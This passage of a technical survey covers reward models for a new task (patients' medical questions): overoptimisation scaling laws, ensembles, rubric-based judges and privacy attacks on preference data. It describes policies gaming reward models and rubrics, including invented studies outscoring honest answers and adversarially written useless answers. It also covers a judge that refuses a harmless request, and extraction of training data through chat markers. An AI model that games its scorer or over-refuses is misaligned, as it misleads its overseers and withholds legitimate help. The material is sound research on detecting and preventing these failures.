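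For the patient-question scorer, early stopping and one of these two regularisers are worth trying before methods that need more resources. The team should compare the two regularisers on its clinicians' sample, since neither is reliably better on every target.

### Meta-learning across domains

A more ambitious method trains the reward model on its actual job, which is to guide policies in many different domains. Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, uses two nested loops. A single update of the reward model works as follows:

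1. Pick one training domain and start with a policy already fine-tuned on example answers from it.
2. Train the policy on those examples for 50 to 200 steps, giving each answer a weight of e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's current score and β controls how strongly scores affect the weights.
3. Take a preference pair from the same domain and check whether the policy now gives the preferred answer the higher probability.
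4. Trace the error back through all the policy's training steps and change the reward model so that the policy would have done better.

The next update uses another domain. Because the same reward model is used for every domain, rules that work in only one are less useful. For a new task, developers need example answers but no preference pairs. They fine-tune a policy on the examples, then train it further with the finished reward model.

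Jia tested the method on 22 held-out distributions: four categories of Amazon reviews and 18 subject areas from Reddit. On Reddit questions, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the ones Reddit users had favoured. It preferred the new method's answers 67% of the time on average, compared with 60% for PPO with a reward model trained on all the other domains together and 55% for supervised fine-tuning alone. The new method came first in all 18 areas. The review results are less informative, because the task was always to write something positive and only the product category changed.

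This method is expensive because each update of the reward model requires a short policy training run. Tracing the error back through that run also requires second-order gradients, which measure how the gradients themselves change. On the Reddit data, the loss fell for about 3,000 steps before settling. If each step was one update of the reward model, the policies took 150,000 to 600,000 training steps in total. Every new task also needs its own examples and policy. Jia measured only the policies, so it is unknown whether the reward model would pick good answers in best-of-N sampling. A team with one target task would probably learn more by spending the same money on clinicians' comparisons.

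### Optimisation creates its own response shift

Even a well-trained reward model makes errors, and choosing the answer with the highest score favours answers that it scored too high. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then expected to be only one point above average in quality. In this case, selecting for higher scores still improves quality, but only by half as much as the score rises.

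Quality can also fall. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep adding points for length well beyond the longest answer in those comparisons. A policy trained on its scores then starts producing answers in that range, where extra length no longer helps. The policy has caused a response shift even though the prompts are the same. Over-optimisation begins when quality stops improving while the score keeps rising.

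Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of this. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and defined true quality (the "gold" score). It labelled comparisons for smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers then optimised answers against those. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found

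best-of-N: gold score gained = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score gained = d · (a − b · ln d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall, and the best-of-N curve peaks at d = a / (2b). Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their quality peaked later and higher. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

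These were GPT-3 models, so the measured constants are of historical interest, but several findings are still useful warnings. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not give better answers at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on the training settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. MedArena's 1,571 votes fall below that, although a scorer already trained on chat would start from a better position.

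Training a policy directly on preference pairs does not avoid overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits such policies. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not remove the decline in quality.

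Regularising a reward model during training delays the decline in quality. Yang and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models, trained on 20,000 preference pairs, to choose among up to 405 candidate responses. The gold score rose by about 0.5 with the ordinary model and 1.5 with the regularised one. In PPO training, quality began to fall early with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the regularised ones. But the gold scorer's training data came from the same collection as the preference pairs and test prompts, so these results don't show how either model would behave on a new task.

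### How far best-of-N moves the answers

The divergence that best-of-N sampling causes has a simple upper bound. Rank all the answers that the reference policy could write by score, and turn each rank into a number u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of N samples has density N · u^(N−1), so its KL divergence from a single sample is the average of ln(N · u^(N−1)). Since ln u averages −1/N for the best of N, this gives

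KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The divergence equals the bound if no two samples tie. Repeated answers make the divergence smaller. If a policy always writes the same answer, best-of-N does not change it, and the divergence is zero. The bound holds for any scorer, including one trained under differential privacy and used only to select answers.

The next table combines the bound with the best-of-N curve above, using invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25. Divergence is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

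| Candidates (N) | Divergence | Quality gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

With these constants, 16 candidates achieve 90% of the greatest possible gain, and getting the last tenth takes 147, about nine times as many. Choosing too large an N does little harm in best-of-N because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Policy training has no such limit on how fast divergence grows. It also uses far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so 1.84 nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods.

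### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons delay over-optimisation but could not say by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit from a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence, then

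average quality gained ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt, so it measures how much the comparisons for one prompt reveal about another. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, and allowing more divergence than the data can support gains nothing further.

If p is 0.01, the second term is 3.0 with 1,000 comparisons, and best-of-N reaches that value at about 56 candidates. With 10,000 comparisons the term is 5.3, which best-of-N reaches at about 545 candidates, but the limit on quality rises only from 2.5 to 3.3 standard deviations. A new task lowers p, because comparisons of chat answers provide little information about answers to patients. The team therefore has a reason to optimise less on patients' questions than on chat, but it can't calculate the right amount because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

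In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels and defined quality, and the scorers had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable quality closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest scorer, ln M itself fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation against 99.2% for the square root, so that test supports very slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the theory with human preferences or real policy training. The theory explains why gains level off but not the decline that follows, which comes from faults in the trained scorer that the theory leaves out.

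### Ensembles and weight averaging

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, usually trained on the same pairs from different random starting points. Where the models disagree, at least one is wrong, so a team can discount the answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting from the average a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores. The penalty could be half the variance, for example.

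| Answer | Scores from three members | Average | Lowest | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Overrated by one member | 4.0, 1.5, 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Overrated by all members | 3.5, 3.4, 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Between the first two answers, the average picks the overrated one, while both cautious rules pick the sound one. Coste and colleagues point out that taking the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. All the rules fail on the third answer.

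The members' scores also need a common zero before the team compares them, because training leaves the level of each member's scores for a prompt arbitrary. The team can set one by subtracting each member's average score for a few reference answers to the same prompt from that member's other scores.

Members often overrate the same answers, because all of them are likely to learn any shortcut that works throughout their shared training pairs. Suppose each member's error has variance v and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The average of k members has error variance

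v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With ρ = 0.8, three members reduce the variance by 13% and a hundred reduce it by only 20%, because adding members doesn't reduce the error they share.

Pretraining the members of an ensemble differently makes them more independent. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when each member has its own pretraining seed, according to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024). But few teams can afford to pretrain several language models, and even ordinary ensembles need extra memory and computing, as Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) note in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. *Scalable Ensembling* reduces these demands by giving one network several reward heads and using the lowest of their scores. Because the heads use the same hidden representations,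 they will probably share many of their errors, so this method may protect less against overoptimisation.

Weight averaging also reduces the computation needed for scoring. Developers train several reward models, average their corresponding weights and keep the single resulting network. Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM, a method of this kind, in 2024. Yang and colleagues count it among the approaches that may need too many resources, since the team still has to train every member. If the members differ only in a linear reward head, the averaged model gives exactly the average of their scores. If their inner layers differ too, it does so only approximately, and the members must start from the same pretrained network for the average to make sense, so averaging can't benefit from separate pretraining. Averaging can cancel quirks that only one member picked up, but it preserves any weight on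 length that all members share. It also hides the members' disagreement, which the team could have used to send doubtful answers to a clinician.

For the patient-question scorer, ensemble members trained on different data are likely to be more useful than members that differ only in their random seeds. One could be trained on chat votes balanced for length, another on forum votes and a third on clinicians' comparisons. They would still share errors that come from their common pretraining.

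### Optimising in steps

No formula tells the team in advance where its own quality curve will peak, and the score itself gives no warning because it continues to rise. The team has to find the peak with expert ratings:

1. Choose a series of steps, such as N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. For policy training, save the policy at regular intervals. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the square root of the divergence grew roughly in line with the number of training steps when there was no penalty, so evenly spaced versions give roughly equal steps along the curve.
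2. Use the same questions at every step. For best-of-N, sample 256 answers to each question once, then take the top-scoring answer among the first 4, the first 16 and so on. With 100 questions, clinicians grade at most 500 answers, and fewer when one answer wins at several steps.
3. Mix the answers from all the steps and hide both the step and the score from the clinicians. Ask about correctness and safety separately from overall quality, since a persuasive answer can also win over an expert.
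4. Stop when the grades level off while the score still rises, and use the last step that brought a clear improvement.

The results might look like these invented figures:

| Candidates (N) | Average score | Clinicians' average grade, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 64 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 256 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Here the team would use 16 candidates. If the difference between two steps has a standard deviation of one grade across questions, a test of 100 questions gives the average difference to within about 0.2 either way. The fall from 3.9 to 3.8 could therefore be chance, but a levelling-off is reason enough to stop, because further optimisation takes more compute and moves the answers further from anything that people have compared.

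The answers whose scores rose most without better grades show what the reward model overrates. Clinicians can compare them with answers from earlier steps, and the team can add these pairs to the training data, retrain the reward model and continue. From their reinforcement-learning curve, Gao and colleagues estimated that covering a total distance d in k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add b · d · ln k to the final quality. They assumed, without testing it, that the curve's coefficients a and b stay the same in every round, and they expect the formula to fail once the rounds become very short. Any question whose answers are used for retraining must also be removed from the set used to decide when to stop, so the team should reserve fresh questions for each round before it begins.

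## Giving the reward model written criteria for the new task

A scorer trained on preference pairs has to infer from the labels why people preferred one answer. A team can also state the reason in writing, by giving a generative reward model criteria for the new task or having the model write some. The model then applies the criteria to each answer. If clinicians decide that every reply about infant fever must ask the baby's age, the team can add that sentence the same day, whereas a trained scorer would need new comparisons. Written criteria can also correct a preference shift, because they replace the original voters' standard. However, the team depends on a language model to interpret the criteria correctly, and on the criteria to cover everything that matters.

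### How DeepSeek-GRM reaches a score

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, described DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters that writes its own criteria for every question. One judgement has three steps:

1. The model reads the question and all the candidate answers, and writes principles, which are short statements of what a good answer to this question should do.
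2. It writes a critique of the answers based on those principles.
3. It gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

Written principles help only if they are good. In a preliminary test on the subtly flawed answers of Chat-Hard, an untrained Gemma 2 model was 59.1% accurate without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with a filtered set. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles. The filtered set included only principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict, so the filtering relied on the test's own labels. A team with a new task has no such labels, so 68.0% is closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy it can expect.

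Liu and colleagues therefore trained the model to write better principles. They first sampled several judgements for each labelled question, discarded the wrong ones, dropped questions the model always got right, and fine-tuned on the rest. For some judgements they revealed the correct answer in the prompt, but the model then sometimes skipped the real critique. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 when the model gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. This reward doesn't measure the quality of the principles, so they improve only if better principles lead to more correct verdicts.

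In use, the model can judge the same answers up to 32 times, with the answers shuffled and new principles each time. A second model, an explicit scorer, estimates whether each judgement is correct, and the developers add up the scores from only the half it rates highest. In an invented example, the model makes four judgements of two answers to "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Answer A lists many remedies, and answer B asks the baby's age and explains when fever is an emergency.

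| Main principle in the judgement | A | B | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about emergencies in young babies | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Asks for missing information | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Covers many remedies | 9 | 5 | No |
| Sounds reassuring | 8 | 5 | No |
| Total of all four | 28 | 26 | |
| Total of the two kept | 11 | 16 | |

Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary explicit scorer from the same language model on all the suitable data. PPE, one of the benchmarks, has one part about preferences and another made up of questions with checkable answers.

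| Scorer (27 billion parameters) | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

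The generative model had the better average and more even results, but the explicit scorer scored higher on both parts of PPE, even when the generative model used 32 filtered judgements. Writing out principles does not help much if the judge cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Still, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5% when Liu and colleagues removed the principles.

Repeated sampling helped less than the paper's headline gain of 3.1 points suggests. That gain compares 32 judgements with a single one sampled with some randomness, which averaged 67.9%. The model reaches 69.9% when it writes its most likely judgement. Over that baseline, 32 times the computing adds 1.1 points, and the filter adds another 1.8. The filter is also a trained scorer, so on a new task it may misjudge critiques for the same reasons that other explicit models misjudge answers.

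### Judges that reason before they choose

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to pick the better of two answers. The judge first classifies the question as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies it and compares the answers against it. For reasoning, it solves the problem and then checks both answers against its solution. Some versions started from ordinary chat models and first learned to imitate about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models. Others started from models that had already learned to reason at length. Both kinds then went through reinforcement learning with the same reward, +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

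| Scorer | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, 70 billion parameters (INF-ORM) | 95.1% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| RM-R1 from a chat model, 32 billion | 91.4% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| RM-R1 from a reasoning model, 32 billion | 90.9% | 69.8% | 83.9% |

RM-R1's advantage over the explicit model comes almost entirely from RM-Bench, where solving the problem first helps. The version built on a reasoning model reached 91.8% on the benchmark's mathematics questions, compared with 73% for the best earlier model. On the two benchmarks used in both papers, RM-R1 performs about as well as the filtered version of DeepSeek-GRM or slightly better, and it needs only one judgement.

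Long reasoning alone does not make a model a good judge. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model not trained specifically as a judge, on 300 RewardBench questions. It did worse than a smaller model they had fine-tuned for judging.

The split between chat and reasoning is awkward for patients' questions. RM-R1's instructions classify questions that need domain knowledge as reasoning and questions about safety as chat, and a question about a feverish baby fits both categories. If the judge treats it as reasoning, it writes its own answer first. If that answer doesn't ask the baby's age, the judge may then prefer a reply with the same omission. RM-R1 also chooses between two answers instead of scoring each one, so picking the best of 16 takes at least 15 comparisons.

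### A rubric with weights and a penalty

Instead of letting the model choose its criteria, a team can supply a rubric for each question. HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 tasks that physicians wrote together with their rubrics, gives positive points for required content and negative points for errors. Before an adjustment for length, the score is

score = (sum of the points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available).

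A case from *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the penalties matter. An 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, has fallen several times and had a bleed in the gut three years ago. The family has heard that falls rule out blood thinners. A standard stroke-risk score gives two points for being 75 or older. The usual rule for apixaban, a blood thinner, allows a reduced dose only if the patient meets at least two of three criteria, which involve age, weight and kidney function. This patient meets the age criterion, but weight and kidney function are not given. The grading criteria, their weights and the answers below are invented for this case.

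| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that falls alone do not rule out blood thinners | +8 | Met | Met |
| Gives two points for age in the stroke-risk score | +7 | Met | Met |
| Asks what caused the earlier bleed | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends reduced apixaban because of age alone | −6 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | (8 + 7 + 5 − 6) / 20 = 0.70 | (8 + 7) / 20 = 0.75 |

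Answer B wins narrowly. Without the negative criterion, answer A would score a perfect 1.00 despite the dosing error. With a penalty of −4 instead of −6, answer A would win 0.80 to 0.75.

In the real case, a language model wrote the rubric, which did not penalize giving the patient only one point for age or reducing the dose without justification. After Dai and colleagues added criteria for both errors, the average reward for a trained policy's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48. The first average was high only because the rubric did not check for these errors.

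### Transfer from mathematics, code and safety to chat

*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that have learned to apply criteria in some domains can do so in others, using generative judges of 7 billion parameters trained on mathematics, code and safety. The usual method pools the data from all three domains and rewards correct verdicts. This can cause interference, where an update that improves one skill damages another. The reward also depends only on the verdict, so a sound critique and a careless one get the same reward if they reach the same verdict.

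Su and colleagues instead trained a separate specialist for each domain, then distilled the three into one student:

1. The student, which starts from the untrained base model, reads a pair of answers and writes a judgement.
2. The specialist for that domain computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the judgement.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave it a lower one.

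The specialists read a page of written criteria for their domain during step 2, but the student does not, so it has to learn to apply them without seeing them. Under the safety criteria, for example, refusing a harmless request is a failure. This matters for questions such as how to "destroy" an opponent in chess. The judge trained on pooled data preferred a refusal, while the distilled judge preferred the chess advice. Adding the criteria raised average accuracy by 1.7 points and lengthened judgements from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

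The next table shows accuracy on domains missing from the training data. With mathematics alone, the student has only one specialist, so there is nothing to pool.

| Trained on | Tested on | Base model | Rewarded for verdicts | Distilled from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Code | 62.93% | 68.57% | 68.91% |
| Mathematics | Safety | 59.91% | 56.25% | 56.14% |
| Mathematics, code | Safety | 59.91% | 55.73% | 58.00% |
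| Mathematics, code, safety | Chat | 59.43% | 58.14% | 60.98% |

On unseen chat, ordinary mixed training left the judge slightly worse than before, while distillation improved it by 1.55 points. Both differences are small, given how much accuracy can vary between training runs. The safety results are more worrying, because even the distilled judge scored below the base model. Judging mathematics and judging code both involve checking whether an answer is right, so training on one helps with the other, but it does little to teach a judge when a refusal is appropriate.

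The results for creative writing conflict. When judges had to pick the best of several texts, the distilled judge scored 52.32%, 5.30 points above the judge trained on pooled data. When they compared two texts at a time, the distilled judge scored 64.96% and the pooled-data judge scored 67.72%. All these figures measure agreement with the benchmarks' existing preference labels, so no new judge graded the results. They also show only how a trained judge behaves without criteria for the new domain, because Su and colleagues did not write criteria for chat and test whether those helped.

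### Transfer from medical rubrics to law and finance

Dai and colleagues studied a different kind of transfer. They trained a policy on medical tasks with rubric rewards and then tested its answers in other fields. Language models wrote all the training tasks and rubrics, and the method, Recursive Reward Improvement, looks for weaknesses in each rubric before the policy can exploit them:

1. One model writes a clinician's request and a rubric based on medical references.
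2. An adversary sees the rubric and writes an answer that earns as many points as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. A judge scores both. Unless the honest answer leads by more than 0.20, the model revises the task and rubric, up to twice. Proposed criteria have to favour the honest answer.
4. The policy trains on the tasks, including those where the adversary still wins.
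5. The weaknesses found change the instructions for writing later tasks and rubrics.

The first rubrics were very weak. In one run, among the tasks whose rubrics needed repair, the honest answer scored higher than the useless one on 0.1% before the repair and on 33% afterwards. The useless answer's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01, so repair typically brought the two answers level but did not put the honest one clearly ahead.

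The table shows how a 27-billion-parameter policy performed on tests not used in its training. The comparison policy also trained on model-written medical tasks, but without the adversary or any improvement to the instructions.

| Test | Untrained score | Gain with unimproved rubrics | Gain with the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench Hard (550 legal and financial tasks) | 0.189 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
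| ProfBench (40 reports in science and business) | 0.345 | 0.047 | 0.080 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 medical tasks) | 0.143 | 0.045 | 0.103 |

The score on legal and financial tasks rose from 0.189 to 0.255, still only about a quarter of the available points. HealthBench Hard tests new questions in the same field, so it doesn't measure performance in a new domain.

Experts wrote the rubrics for these tests, but GPT-5.5-Chat graded the answers against them, and the same model had given the rewards during training. The policy may have partly learned to satisfy this particular judge. Dai and colleagues had GPT-5.4, the official judge for HealthBench Professional, regrade the answers on that benchmark. The full method's lead over the comparison policy shrank only slightly, from 12.4 to 11.3 points. That is reassuring, but they did not regrade the law or finance answers, and both judges come from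 OpenAI.

The adversary's contribution is also uncertain. On HealthBench Professional, a smaller policy improved from 0.424 to 0.506 when the instructions for writing tasks and rubrics evolved without an adversary, and to 0.533 with one. About three quarters of the gain came from better instructions. For a team building a reward model, the main limit is that the experiment transferred only the policy to a new field. The judge had an expert's rubric for every legal question, so the experiment does not show that medical criteria can grade legal answers.

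### How a policy satisfies a rubric without answering well

A policy trained on a rubric can over-optimise it, as it can any other score. This is easy to do with discharge summaries and referral letters because they have a fixed form, and a policy can earn points on a weak rubric by reproducing that form. On such writing tasks, the smaller policy's score rose only from 0.194 to 0.199 with unimproved rubrics, but reached 0.590 with the full method.

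Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 cases in which the answer with the top rubric score lost a comparison by a judge that had not seen the rubric. Another language model sorted them by cause. These are the shares for the medical runs:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loose wording | 35% | Two equivalent notes scored 1.00 and 0.68 because one used a synonym |
| No penalty for an error | 33% | An answer broke a rule for coding diagnoses but met all four criteria |
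| No fault in the rubric | 12% | The comparison had preferred an answer that was no better |
| Evidence the judge cannot check | 10% | Invented studies scored 0.69, and an honest report that no trials existed scored 0.14 |
| Wrong or one-sided criterion | 9% | An answer defending the other side of a disputed question scored 0 |
| No credit for necessary content | 1% | A minimal answer earned full points |

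A longer list of required topics would therefore fix little. Criteria work better when they require a specific statement that the judge can check. For example, a passing mention is enough to satisfy "Discusses kidney function", so a better criterion is "Says that the apixaban dose depends on weight and kidney function, which are still unknown". The whole answer also needs a separate check for errors, because nobody can list every possible mistake in advance.

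### When written criteria are the better choice

Written criteria most clearly help when a team has few preference comparisons but can say what a good answer must contain. They also make a score easier to check. If the scorer rejects an answer about fever, a clinician can see which criterion the answer failed and correct the criterion or the verdict. A written critique is weaker evidence of why an answer was rejected, because training rewards the verdict and the stated reasons may not be what produced it.

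An explicit, trained scorer needs less **computation** than a judge when there are many answers to score, because it reads each answer only once. Dai and colleagues asked their judge about each criterion separately and took the majority of three votes. With four criteria, that makes 12 judgements per answer and 192 for a best-of-16 choice. Comparing 16 answers in pairs, with a judge that writes as much as the one in *RM-OPD*, would take about 66,000 tokens per question. Training an explicit scorer on the judge's choices, as in the QuarkMed pipeline, reduces the computation, but the scorer will also learn the judge's mistakes.

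The wording of both the criteria and the question affects a generative judge's verdicts. In RMGAP, paraphrasing the prompt often changed how such judges ranked the answers. To test the criteria's wording, the team can write two versions of each criterion and check whether the verdicts agree.

**Judges are biased.** The judge that compared answers without a rubric tended to choose the longer or tidier one, and it could not verify laws, thresholds or arithmetic. Asking the judge about one specific criterion at a time leaves less room for such a bias, but a judge that has not learned the dosing rule will apply even a precise criterion badly. The team should compare the judge's verdicts on single criteria with clinicians' verdicts, and use a judge from a different developer to evaluate the final policy.

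**Some expertise is hard to write down.** A clinician may notice that an answer puts the least urgent advice first, or that its tone will stop a frightened parent from calling a doctor, without having a rule for either. Comparisons can capture these judgements because the clinician only has to choose the better answer. To find out how much the rubric misses, the team can look at pairs where two clinicians independently prefer the same answer but the rubric scores the other higher. If the clinicians can explain their choice, the explanation becomes a new criterion. If they can't, those pairs are good training data for an explicit scorer that works alongside the rubric.

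### Who writes the criteria, and what to do when they disagree

As of early 2026, rubric rewards were still mostly limited to rubrics that people had written, according to *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*. Language models can now draft thousands of rubrics, but the failures above are a reason to check these drafts before using them in medicine. For patients' questions, at least two clinicians should independently list the required content and the dangerous errors before they see a model's draft, because the draft could bias them. Patients or other laypeople should write the criteria for whether an answer is understandable, because clinicians are poor judges of what people without medical training can follow. A language model can then search the combined list for gaps and test it by writing useless answers that satisfy it.

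Clinicians will disagree about some criteria and more often about weights, and averaging their weights hides the disagreement. In the atrial fibrillation example, suppose one clinician sets the penalty for the unjustified dose at −6 and another sets it at −4. Answer B scores higher under the first clinician's weights, and answer A scores higher under the second's. The average penalty of −5 gives both answers 0.75, although neither clinician considers them equally good. The team should keep both sets of weights and score every answer under each. The disagreement matters only when the two sets rank a pair of answers differently, and those pairs should go to a third clinician or stay out of the training data.

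The record for each criterion should contain its author, the guideline or study behind it, the date, the weight each clinician gave it and the reason for any objection. The date matters because a criterion can become wrong when a guideline changes. If clinicians disagree because practice varies, the criterion should accept every defensible option and require a reason, for example "recommends treatment X or Y and gives a reason that fits this patient". Otherwise the policy learns one clinician's habit as if it were medical fact.

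## Deciding what to protect and whether to collect it

Clinicians can write criteria without reading anything patients wrote, but preference pairs for the patient-question scorer require real patient questions. Before collecting any, the team should know what a trained model can reveal about the people whose data it was trained on. The team can then choose whom to protect, and it may find that the data never need to leave the place where patients typed them.

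### What a preference pair gives away

A person's choice between two answers can reveal what they believe. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn that preferences on political or ethical prompts may reveal a person's views or group membership, which could lead to harassment or discrimination at work. Preferences on medical prompts can be just as revealing. If a woman who is eight weeks pregnant asks about her options and prefers the answer that leaves out abortion, her choice suggests a moral or religious conviction.

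A prompt can also identify its writer without naming them. For example, a user might ask, "I'm the only midwife on the island and I've just been diagnosed with epilepsy. Can I still drive to births?" The question contains no name, date or address for a filter to remove, but anyone on the island would know who wrote it.

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) argues that preference signals drawn from the World Values Survey may pose a privacy risk when a language model trains on them, even though respondents are anonymous and their answers are pooled into averages. Part of the concern is group privacy, since an average for a region reveals something about everyone who lives there.

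Clinicians who label the pairs, the team's own staff and anyone who breaks into the database could learn these things from the raw text, and only access controls, encryption and deletion protect against that. Other people see only the trained model or its outputs, and the attacks below show how much they can recover.

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record or a good guess at it. Learning that the record was in the data can be harmful in itself. If all the questions in the training data came from patients of an HIV clinic, a man who once saw a question on his partner's phone could learn from the attack that his partner attends the clinic.

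The attack works because training leaves a trace. A policy trained directly on a pair gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the reference policy does, and the rejected answer a lower one. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, turned this into a score for a whole pair:

attack score = π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) − π(rejected) / π₀(rejected).

A high score suggests that the pair was in the training data. AUROC measures how well the scores rank training pairs above unseen ones, and guessing gives 0.50. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on questions and voted answers from Stack Exchange.

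| Training | Attack on the preferred answer | Attack on the rejected answer | Attack on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| PPO with a reward model | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

A DPO policy trains directly on the preference pairs, while a PPO policy learns from them only through the reward model's scores. In this experiment, the PPO policy was more private than the DPO policy, and its output quality, measured by average reward, was also higher.

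Exposure depends heavily on the task. When the same model learned to write positive film reviews, the attack on pairs reached only 0.56 for DPO and 0.51 for PPO. That task is so easy that the DPO model could tell preferred from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy after training on a fifth of the data, so memorising individual pairs would have helped it little. Patients' questions are probably closer to Stack Exchange, where each question is specific and the better answer is hard to pick. Feng and colleagues also derived a bound under which exposure grows as the dataset shrinks, which is a concern for a team with only a thousand comparisons from clinicians.

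The attack assumes access to the reference model, but it still worked with a model of a different size from the same family. The AUROC for DPO on Stack Exchange pairs was then 0.86 to 0.88.

Because the attacks targeted the policy, the results don't show that training through a reward model is safe. A reward model trains directly on the preference pairs, as a DPO policy does, so a team that publishes its reward model or lets outsiders query it for scores may expose more about those pairs than the PPO results suggest. Feng and colleagues did not test this.

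A few people can also be completely exposed even when the average risk looks low. An attack that recognises 4% of the training pairs with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUROC of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52, the same as the figure for PPO. The recognisable 4% could well be the unusual cases, such as the midwife's.

Later work gives another reason for caution about indirect training. *Leaky Students* (2026) studied distillation in which a student model writes its own text and never receives the reference answers that guide its training. The paper's attack still detected membership better than every earlier method tested, on fifteen targets in three domains, and some leakage remained detectable from text alone.

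### Getting training data back out

Extraction goes further than membership inference, because the attacker needs no record to start with. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a simple method in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. Chat models learn during fine-tuning that a special marker opens the user's turn. Given only that marker, a model writes a user's question itself, and often an answer too.

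Barbero and colleagues generated a million samples in this way from OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public, and searched its fine-tuning data for the nearest match to each. They found almost no copies when they compared the texts letter by letter, but many more when they compared meaning, using a model that turns text into lists of numbers. They estimate that letter-by-letter matching misses at least nine tenths of what can be extracted. In one match, a generated arithmetic question had the same numbers, correct answer and working as a training example and differed only in its wrong options.

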